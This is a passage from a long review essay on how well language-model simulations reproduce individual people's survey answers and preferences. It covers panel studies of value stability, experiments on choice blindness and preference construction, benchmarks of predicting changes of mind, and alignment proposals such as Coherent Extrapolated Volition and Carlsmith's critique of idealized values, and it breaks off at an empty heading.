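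The best-supported explanation is that the mega-study's questions were less closely related to the information the model was given. A participant's view of sex between teenagers, for example, helps a lot in predicting whether they think sex before marriage is wrong, and the survey simulation's input included that view. Park and colleagues tested this explanation with GPT-4o on 100 participants. Accuracy was 64.3% when they hid only the answer to be predicted and 60.2% when they hid the whole block of related questions. GPT-4o's demographic simulations scored 56.2% on the full sample, so hiding the related questions removed roughly half of the survey simulation's advantage over them.

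The correlation also varies with the subject of the question. When GPT-4o simulated people from their interviews, the correlation across people was 0.96 for marital status and 0.84 for political views, both of which the interviewer had asked about. It was 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted, 0.22 for confidence in Congress, and 0.14 for spending on roads. These last three figures are similar to those in the mega-study.

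Ordinary panel data show the same pattern. In Jia and colleagues' study of Dutch households, adding answers from separate, earlier surveys raised the score by only 2.4 points over background facts alone. The games are also unlike the data used to build the simulations, and on them Park and colleagues' own simulations scored below the mega-study's average.

Park and colleagues also repeated Peng and colleagues' tests for distortions on their own participants and questions. The demographic simulations failed in the way the mega-study had described. They agreed 75% of the time with a simulation given no information about the person, but only 61% of the time with the person. The combined simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time, more than with the demographic simulation (69%) or the simulation given no information (64%). Simulations given only an interview or only a survey still agreed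 slightly more with the demographic simulation than with the person.

In the same tests, simulations given only demographic facts differed in accuracy by 7.9 points between political groups, and those given the full record differed by 5.2. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently people repeated their own answers. Some of the apparent bias against certain groups may therefore arise because their members change their answers more often.

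These reruns show that the distortions can be avoided when the record is detailed and the questions are close to what it covers. Finding out whether this holds for the mega-study's questions would require putting them to the people Park and colleagues interviewed, or interviewing the participants in *Twin-2K-500*. Outsiders would find either difficult, because the interviews are private and only the Columbia team can contact its participants.

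### When simulated answers can replace real ones

A researcher might only need a simulation to get the average right, not each person. The simulations in the mega-study missed the real average by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give an equally good estimate. Adding more simulations doesn't help, because they all share the same bias. Park and colleagues report an error of 0.16 standard deviations for their combined simulation, which by the same rough calculation is about as accurate as asking 40 people.

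Old surveys can estimate the distribution of a group's answers better than simulations of its members. The public 2022 General Social Survey, which had entirely different respondents, matched the distribution of answers among Park and colleagues' participants more closely than any of the simulations did. It was useless for predicting individuals' answers, and it only covers questions that someone has already asked.

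Simulated answers are safer as a supplement to real ones. Park and colleagues cite a "mixed subjects" design, which treats them as potentially informative observations alongside human data. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how this can work. Suppose a researcher holds records for a very large group, simulates everyone's answer to a new question, and asks 500 of them the same question for real:

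estimate = average real answer of the 500 + b × (average simulated answer of everyone − average simulated answer of the 500)

If the 500 are unusual, their simulations will tend to be unusual in the same direction, and the bracket corrects for that. A constant bias in the simulations cancels out, so the "shifted" simulation of Ana, Ben and Chloe would be ideal here, even though it was wrong about every answer. The "uniform" one would be useless. With the best choice of b, the 500 real answers are as informative as 500 ÷ (1 − r²) real answers would be without simulations, where r is the correlation across people.

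| Example | r | 500 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Game choices, from interviews | 0.11 | 506 |
| Average outcome in the mega-study | 0.20 | 521 |
| Big Five traits, from interviews | 0.56 | 728 |

The simulations save the researcher 21 interviews out of 521 at the mega-study's level of accuracy, and almost a third at the level reached for personality. Researchers can find out how accurate their own simulations are by estimating r from the same 500 real answers.

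This works for averages, but comparisons between subgroups are harder. Park and colleagues checked whether the five experiments affected some groups more than others. Among people, 2 of 30 such differences were statistically reliable, about as many as chance would produce. The combined simulations produced 12 reliable differences, 11 of which did not appear among the people.

A simulation's individual answers are most useful if they come with a reliable indication of which are likely to be wrong. When the researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. On a standard score for forecasts, the combined simulation also did 28% better than using the overall distribution of answers as the forecast, while the demographic simulation did 3% better. A researcher could therefore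 accept the confident predictions and ask the person only the questions whose predictions are uncertain.

Simulating people saves money only if there are enough questions. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. After that, a combined simulation cost less than a cent per answer, while the participants cost about 12 cents per answer in the second round. At those prices, the savings cover the $60 after roughly 550 questions per person, more than twice as many as the second round contained.

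## How stable values and preferences are when measured again

Panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions at intervals, show whether values and preferences stay stable long enough to be copied.

### Values over twelve years

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of Schwartz's ten values seven times. They calculated rank-order stability, which is the correlation across people between scores for the same value at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place when ranked by, for example, how much they care about security.

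Averaged over the nine values, the correlation was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020, so most of the change in people's relative positions appeared within a year. If their positions had changed as much every year as in the first, the correlation would have been almost zero by 2020. Much of the first year's change must therefore have been noise or short-lived change. If all of it was, Spearman's correction gives a 12-year correlation of about 0.83 (0.44 ÷ 0.53) for the values themselves.

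Other studies report quite different figures. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reviews earlier work and gives averages for two shorter intervals. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart.

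| Time between measurements | Sample | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Earlier research | 0.75 |
| 1–2 years | Earlier research | 0.56 |
| 1 year | Dutch panel | 0.53 |
| 4 years | Young adults, first interval | 0.69 |
| 4 years | Young adults, second interval | 0.77 |
| 12 years | Dutch panel | 0.44 |

The young adults' scores were more stable over four years than the Dutch panel's were over one, although people's values usually change most when they are young. This may be because the Dutch panel rated an older list of words and phrases, such as "an exciting life", which produced noisier scores. Noisier scores correlate less from one measurement to the next even if nobody changes, so a stability figure depends on the questionnaire as well as the people.

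Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their own values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Even the median correlation is partly due to priorities that most people share, such as ranking benevolence above power. A simulation built in 2008 would therefore have had the wrong priorities for some people by 2020.

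A correlation is unaffected by any shift that everyone shares, so it doesn't show how much the average changed. In the Dutch panel, the average importance of stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale among Millennials and by about a fifth of a point among Baby Boomers. The average for conformity hardly moved, but individual scores for it correlated at only 0.43 over the 12 years. An average can stay nearly the same while many individual scores change, because the rises and falls cancel out.

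Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered in both the first and last years and in between, and these people's values may be unusually stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the panel with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, most of whom had answered only some of the surveys. They also found that values changed within people, especially in the younger age groups. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years and found that all values changed up to the age of 40. As people aged, they put more weight on caring for others and on security and tradition, and less on success and power. A simulation of a 25-year-old probably needs updating sooner than one of a 60-year-old.

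### Settled dispositions and active updating

When someone's answer changes, they may have changed their mind for good, or they may go back to their old answer next time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how people answer a repeated question:

- **Settled dispositions:** answer = the person's fixed baseline + a temporary influence
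- **Active updating:** answer = the person's previous answer + a new influence

In the first model, a bad day or a news story affects only one answer, while in the second it also affects every later answer. Two surveys are not enough to distinguish the models. Suppose Ines and Omar each rate from 1 to 7 how much the government should do to reduce income differences.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
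|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (settled) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Omar (updating) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

After two surveys their records are identical. The third shows that Ines has gone back to her usual view, while Omar has kept his new one. Even this isn't proof, because Omar may have had a baseline of about 4 all along and given an unusual answer in 2020. With hundreds of people, though, such accidents average out, and Kiley and Vaisey can estimate which earlier answer is the better guide to the third:

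predicted third answer = a + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

The constant a allows for shifts in the whole population, and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. The important parameter is φ. If people have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update, the first answer adds nothing useful to the second, and φ approaches 1. With a = 0 and β = 1, the predicted next answer for someone who answered 6 and then 4 is 5 when φ is 0.5 and 4 when φ is 1.

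Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose participants answered three times over four years. For about 40% of the questions they found no evidence of updating, and for most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question, on whether abortion should be legal after rape, had a fairly high φ of 0.62. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If none of these changes had been lasting, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third survey. 147 did, which they count as evidence of lasting change in about 18 people. That is probably too low, because some people who really changed would have been among the 129 anyway. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and half of the others repeated theirs, 37 people changed for good, which is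 less than 2% of the sample.

Lasting change was more common for party membership, churchgoing and gay rights, which were prominent in American politics at the time. A new habit such as going to church also brings new friends who help to keep it up. Sometimes answers changed because the thing being asked about had changed. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all because a new president took office between two of the surveys. People showed some updating in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative up to the age of 30, but none afterwards.

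A second method gave an even stronger result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The settled model can also fit people whose answers change, such as someone who has never thought about a policy and answers almost at random.

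Four years is a short time, however. Lersch replied in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) with panels lasting up to 36 years and a third model, in which each person starts from a different view and drifts steadily in their own direction. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, and the settled model for 112. But the drift was slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. On a scale where people typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, that is a tenth of a point.

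Edelmann and colleagues argue that the useful question is how much people change, since over a long enough period nearly everyone changes a little. They divided the variation in answers to 609 questions, from seven panels in five countries, into three parts:

| Source of variation | Typical share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between people | 55–70% |
| Steady change within a person | 3–8% |
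| Everything else, including noise and short-lived change | 22–37% |

Excluding the last row, change within a person accounted for a median of 9.4% of the variation. The method assumes that people change at a constant rate, so if someone turned against immigration for five years and then changed back, it would treat most of that change as noise.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone simulating a person over 30. On most of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, a four-year-old answer was about as useful as a two-year-old one, and the average of the two was better than either. A simulation that relies on the latest answer will often reproduce a passing mood. For party membership or churchgoing, the latest answer deserves more weight.

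### Choosing who gets a kidney

Panel surveys mostly ask for opinions, one question at a time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, instead had people make the same moral choices several times within about a week. Participants saw pairs of invented patients and decided which of the two should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight factors:

- years of life gained from the transplant
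- years on the waiting list
- number of dependent children
- expected working hours after the transplant
- chance of rejecting the kidney
- obesity
- drinking before diagnosis
- past violent crimes

Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and factors in a new order each time so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed data from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average.

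The researchers measured two kinds of stability. One, response stability, is how often a person gives their more common answer when a comparison is repeated. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven factors favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the factors were evenly divided.

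Keswani and colleagues point out that people's answers were also less stable when they found a comparison harder, used more factors or, to a lesser extent, took longer. They conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But the noisy-choice model predicts more changes on hard comparisons even if a person's values stay the same, so the link with difficulty doesn't show whether the person has changed.

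Model stability gets closer to that question. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model of how much weight the person gave each factor. They then had the models from two sessions choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the models agreed, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

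If the models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.7. Scores were slightly lower for sessions further apart (correlation −0.12), so people's way of deciding may have drifted a little even within days. However, a model with eight weights fitted to only 60 answers will itself be unreliable, especially for someone who answers erratically. This may be one reason the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65).

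Splitting people at the middle of each measure gave four groups.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 people, who relied more and more on their most important factor | 49 people, who started with more factors but also simplified |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 people, who used many factors and kept doing so | 153 people, who used the most factors and kept changing the weights |

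Simplifying is different from making random errors. Suppose Tomas has to choose between a patient who would gain 15 years of life and a patient who would gain 10 but has three children. In the first session he considers both factors and chooses the parent. By the fourth he considers only years of life and always chooses the other patient. His answers change only on pairs where children used to decide the choice, and they always change in favour of the patient who would gain more years. If he were making random errors, he would usually choose the parent in every session and occasionally choose the other patient, with most errors on pairs he found nearly equal. A simulation could learn his simpler rule from his later answers, but it could only estimate how often he makes random errors.

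Choices alone don't show why Tomas simplified. He may have been tired by the fourth session, in which case his first answers reflect his values better. Or making so many decisions may have taught him what he cares about, and then a simulation should copy his later answers. Keswani and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart requires asking people for their reasons. But at the end of the study, the people with the most stable responses tended to describe more factors as important than their choices suggested they had used.

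To test how instability affects prediction, the researchers also trained models on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model was less accurate for all four groups. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the researchers sorted people by how inconsistent their answers were, and nobody can reliably predict inconsistent answers.

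For people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session became less accurate as the person made more choices afterwards. This happened for three of the four training sessions. Constant random error would make a model equally inaccurate throughout, so at least some of these people's preferences seem to have drifted. The choices were hypothetical, and doctors who make such decisions for a living might have steadier preferences.

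### When the question shapes the answer

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked, and so have no existing preference for noise to hide. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research in this tradition. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

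Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated the effect of pricing in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Participants chose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and later priced each bet separately. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Nobody could say which bet such a person preferred, but repeating either task in the same form would not reveal the problem if they gave the same answers each time.

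The panel results fit the view that people construct their opinions when asked just as well as they fit the view that people hold fixed opinions. If Ines makes up her answer each time from whatever comes to mind, and the same sorts of things usually come to mind, her answers will vary around a steady average. Kiley and Vaisey's method would classify her as settled whether she constructs her answers this way or holds a fixed opinion. A simulation could still predict her answers well, as long as it received the question in the same form as she did.

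Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people can fail to notice when someone has reversed their choice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13% of the switches immediately and at most 26% in total, and when they missed one, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

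Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of them. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

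Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to object. In a later study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and had moved further if they had given arguments for them. Politeness is unlikely to explain this shift.

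Another objection is that people may know their preferences but pay little attention to the photograph in their hand. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe carefully how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the switches. This suggests that people can often recover their reasons with help, though they usually don't try.

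Failing to notice a switch also doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Someone might pick the same face every time and still accept the wrong photograph in conversation. The experiments are stronger evidence that people's explanations, which many simulations take from interviews, are unreliable. Someone who fluently defends an opinion might have defended the opposite equally well.

### What retest agreement measures

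Strandberg and colleagues found that a false belief about an earlier answer can change a person's opinion, so in a retest, a true memory of that answer can presumably keep the opinion from changing. Kiley and Vaisey consider whether people repeat earlier answers to seem consistent, even after changing their minds, but doubt that this happened much in their data, because the answers varied too much. However, their surveys were two years apart, and people remember their answers better after two weeks. Answering a survey may also make people's opinions firmer.

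Noise and real change lower retest agreement, while memory raises it. A simulation can score higher than retest agreement, so it is a benchmark rather than a strict ceiling. This invented example with a yes-or-no question shows how far apart the two scores can be. The last column gives the best score a simulation could get against people's first answers if it knew exactly how each person tended to answer at the time.

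| What people do | Retest agreement | Best possible simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always give the same answer, and 40% answer at random | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone gives their usual answer 89% of the time | 80% | 89% |
| Everyone is certain, but 20% change their minds between surveys | 80% | 100% |
| As in the first row, but people who answer at random remember and repeat half of their first answers | 90% | 80% |

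The first three rows have the same retest agreement, but the best possible simulation's score ranges from 80% to 100%. In the last row, memory raises the benchmark to a level that no simulation could reach without seeing the answers.

Better-designed retests can separate these cases. Changing the order of questions and mixing in new ones, as Keswani and colleagues did, makes earlier answers harder to remember. A third survey shows whether changes last. Asking the same person many times shows whether they have a firm preference or choose almost at random.

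Park and colleagues' 79.5% comes from a single repeat after two weeks. Judging by the panel studies, few people would have changed their minds for good in that time, so the remaining 20.5% is probably mostly noise and passing moods. Some of the 79.5% may come from people remembering their first answers, but how much is unknown. A simulation could legitimately score 82% on the same questions, and one that scored 79% might still have room to improve.

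## Predicting how a person would change their mind

Most changes in a person's answers don't last, so a simulation can often do well by assuming that the person will think next month what they think now. Lasting changes are harder to simulate because the simulation has to predict what would change the person's mind and by how much. Two recent benchmarks test this over short periods. One uses real people's reactions to hypothetical situations, and the other uses invented people whose lives change over six months.

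### Reactions to new circumstances

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) asked people about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. Participants rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10, and the importance of reasons such as privacy or fairness from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical situations, such as rents falling by 15% after the zoning change, or the authorities keeping camera footage for only 48 hours. A chatbot also interviewed them about each topic. More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept the 54 who passed their quality checks.

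Of the benchmark's 1,742 questions, 356 are about a person's current views, such as whether they think more reliable technology increases or reduces support for cameras. The other 1,386 are about the ratings they gave for the hypothetical situations. A predicted rating counts as correct if it is within one point on the five-point scale or within two points on the ten-point scale.

| | Current views | Views in new circumstances |
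|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best model | 77.6% (Qwen-plus) | 68.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| People themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

When predicting people's current views, the best model closes 62% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's agreement with their own answers on a retest, but it closes only 38% when predicting their views in new circumstances. These shares are rough because the retest figures come from 13 people and have a margin of error of about five points. Within that margin, the first share could be anywhere from 49% to 83%, and the second from 32% to 46%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

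The models were much better at predicting which way someone would move than whether they would move at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 89% for direction but only 49% for detecting a change, compared with 97% and 80% when people were retested themselves. It tended to predict no change. This weakness is hard to see in its combined score of 77% because direction makes up 70% of that score.

These hypothetical reactions are also not quite changes of mind. Someone who opposes cameras but would accept them if the footage were deleted after two days may have a single, settled view about privacy, under which some camera policies are acceptable and others are not. Predicting their second answer means applying their existing views to a new case. And people can be wrong about how they would react. A tenant who says that lower rents would win them over might feel differently once the tower block is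 built.

To find out what the models relied on, Li, Mo and colleagues changed the information that they gave GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o received | Current views | Views in new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's answers on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The person's own answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's own answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

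The first three rows all fall below the most-common-answer baseline. GPT-4o needed the person's views on the topic itself, and their answers on another topic helped very little. If the model had inferred someone's broader values, such as independence or fairness, from their answers about cameras, those values should have helped it with healthcare. Li, Mo and colleagues conclude that the models match related remarks within a topic instead of modelling how a person reasons. But a short interview about cameras may contain little that bears on healthcare, in which case even a close friend might struggle.

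Part of the drop may simply be because the answers on the same topic include the person's original ratings, and a model can score well by staying close to those. The study's main baselines, random guessing and the most common answer, don't show how well a method would do by repeating each person's original rating.

Longer interviews barely helped. Using the whole interview instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on current views by about five points, with a wide margin of error, and changed accuracy on new circumstances by less than a point. In a smaller test on 23 people's views of cameras, the researchers replaced everything after the first seven answers with questions and answers about the weather, and the model did about as well. When they removed the first seven answers instead, accuracy fell sharply. People seem to give their main reasons early, so an interviewer may do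 better to ask directly about new situations than to ask more questions on the same topic.

### Preferences before and after a life event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured actual changes in people's preferences by following 160 participants for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk-taking, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

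The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this rule, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It would be 70% with a cut-off of one point, 46% with two and 7% with four.

It is also unclear how many of these changes the events caused. Suppose each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points or more for an unrelated reason, such as a passing mood or a misread question. Two to five of the six ratings would then move that much after about 18% of events, even if the events had no effect. Events that participants postponed or cancelled would make a natural comparison, but the main estimate leaves them out. That estimate also covers only one two-week interval, so some ratings may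 have later returned to their earlier values.

The participants were not typical either. Nearly all were under 40, when values change more, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They had planned the events, which excludes most of the shocks people think of as life-changing, such as a bereavement or a sudden redundancy.

The survey could also provide a benchmark that most studies of simulations lack, because participants predicted their own future ratings. Economists have found that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. A simulation that predicted someone's ratings better than that person had would be useful even if its score were fairly low.

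### Simulated users with outdated preferences

Li, Paranjape and colleagues used the survey to choose how often preferences would change in a much larger group of simulated users. Their program created 360 of these users and wrote six months of conversations between each one and an AI assistant, about 4,300 messages per user. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user then mentioned the event to the assistant without saying what they now preferred.

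One synthetic user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia and, after a breakup, likes the assistant to comfort them with stories and imagery. After a fire at the restaurant, a national award and other events, the program changes this preference to one for step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, the user asks for a confidence boost, and the model being tested must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, while another, a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, fits the outdated preference.

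The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The average was 26.3%, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores were this low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. This left 4,245 questions and removed any where general knowledge pointed to the right answer.

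When a preference had changed and the models answered wrongly, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models favoured the outdated option over the other wrong ones, but how strongly depended on which language model had written the conversations. The effect was clear in conversations written by OpenAI's o3 (38.2%) and almost absent in the other two sets (25.7% and 24.6%), which contain three-quarters of the questions. In a separate test with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the figure was 47.7%.

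The models did almost as badly on unchanged preferences (27.9% average accuracy) as on changed ones (25.1%), so most of their difficulty on this benchmark has little to do with changes of mind.

A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. The researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what two newer models received.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
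|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so difficulty finding the right passages was not the models' main problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, which suggests that the models had failed to infer the change from the event. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after reading that sentence, so it also had trouble applying a preference it had been told.

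The models did worse with notes, even though they had instructions to record any preference that had changed. A simulation that works from a summary of someone's record could have the same problem if the summary leaves out an event such as a promotion or a fire. Asking the person occasionally whether their preferences have changed would be an easy remedy.

Because the test users are synthetic, these scores don't measure how well a model predicts a real person's changes of mind. The survey determined how often preferences changed and by how much, but a language model decided how each event would affect each user. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. People therefore mostly share the language model's expectations, but those expectations could still be wrong. A real restaurant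 owner, for example, might want stories more than ever after a fire. Favouring outdated preferences is also only one kind of error. Most events in the survey had no large effect, so a simulation that inferred a new preference from every event would often be wrong about real people.

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) found a related weakness, also using synthetic people. In the study, 34 language models read the same stories about six workdays in the lives of 300 invented employees and rated states such as engagement and trust after each day. On average, the models got the direction of 84% of known relationships right, for instance that conscientious people are more engaged. But they did not reproduce the correlations that earlier research had found within one person over time. So a model that correctly predicts which people enjoy work more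 can still fail to predict what makes a particular person enjoy it more on some days than on others.

### Which change of mind counts

Suppose a simulation could predict every change of mind. Hannah opposes street cameras, and the simulation predicts that she would support them after a week of reading crime statistics, oppose them more strongly after a week with civil-liberties lawyers, and support them after a burglary next door. All three predictions could be right, and someone who wanted to act on Hannah's values would still have to decide which of these changes of mind to go by. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that more predictions of her behaviour can't settle that.

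One popular answer is to listen to the person she would become after ideal reflection. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version of this as the initial goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. To find people's volition in harder cases, the AI would work out what they would want if they:

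- knew more
- thought faster and more clearly
- were more like the people they wish they were
- had developed further in one another's company

The third condition covers desires that people would rather not have. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

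Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on wishes that cohere across humanity, and not to serve each person separately. But it would first have to extrapolate individuals, which amounts to simulating people far beyond anything in their records. He suggests three measures of how far to trust the result, and describes them as provisional:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. Hannah's is large if her view depends on what she happens to read first.
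- **Muddle** is how much a person's wishes contradict one another. Someone who would refuse a banana if they got one, and complain if they didn't, is muddled.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

If spread and muddle are too large, the AI should leave the decision open, ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess. Distance matters more for instructions than for warnings. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes.

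Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people who extrapolate one another's wishes. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. The same rule would suit a simulation of one person, which could tell Hannah that the crime statistics would probably change her mind and leave her to read them.

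### Defining a goal by what someone would conclude

In 2012 Paul Christiano proposed a more formal version of the idea, known as indirect normativity. It defines an AI's goal in three steps:

1. Use detailed records of a person to define a mathematical model of how they would respond to anything.
2. Describe an imaginary setting in which the modelled person has as much time and computing power as they want, and can use it to study, consult others or build better tools for thinking.
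3. Define the AI's goal as whatever the person finally writes down.

Running this process would take impossibly long, but the AI only has to estimate its outcome, much as a mathematician can say something about a sum without finishing it. For example, an AI could be confident that Hannah would not end up asking for everyone's death but unsure what she would conclude about cameras.

This approach avoids one difficulty with inferring values from behaviour: the researcher no longer has to write down which of Hannah's actions are mistakes, because the simulated Hannah decides that herself. The researcher still has to assume that her final verdict counts for more than her present one, and that she would stay sane and recognisably herself in a setting no human has experienced. Small errors in the model that are harmless when it predicts a survey answer could build up over centuries of simulated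 thought.

### Different reflection, different values

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that ideal reflection has a single result. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, there is no independent truth about values to check the result against, so the choice of reflection procedure matters a great deal. He argues that people who learned the same things in a different order might end up with very different values.

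A simple model shows how that could happen. Hannah rates her support for cameras at 5 out of 10. One book argues for an 8 and another for a 2. She moves halfway towards a book's position if it is within three points of her own, and otherwise dismisses the book as extreme.

| Reading order | At the start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable book first | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
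| Critical book first | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Hannah reads both books in either case, but the first shifts her views far enough from the second book's position that that book seems extreme. Either way, she would say afterwards that she had reflected properly and had been right to dismiss the second book.

Some influences are also hard to classify. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors would turn them into an egoist. Before reading it, the altruist would probably call the change brainwashing, but afterwards they would call it insight. A simulation could predict this change perfectly without showing which description is right.

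Letting Hannah choose how she should reflect might not solve the problem, because she may be as torn about that as she is about cameras, and her present choice could be a mistake that better reflection would correct. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, because someone has to decide how to idealise her first. Her approval of the procedure after going through it isn't enough either. Carlsmith points out that someone who had been brainwashed into maximising paperclips could easily approve of the brainwashing.

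Adding more checks doesn't obviously solve the problem. If ten copies of Hannah think for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for longer might find a mistake. Any stopping point seems arbitrary when the result is supposed to define what she values.

### Replies to Carlsmith

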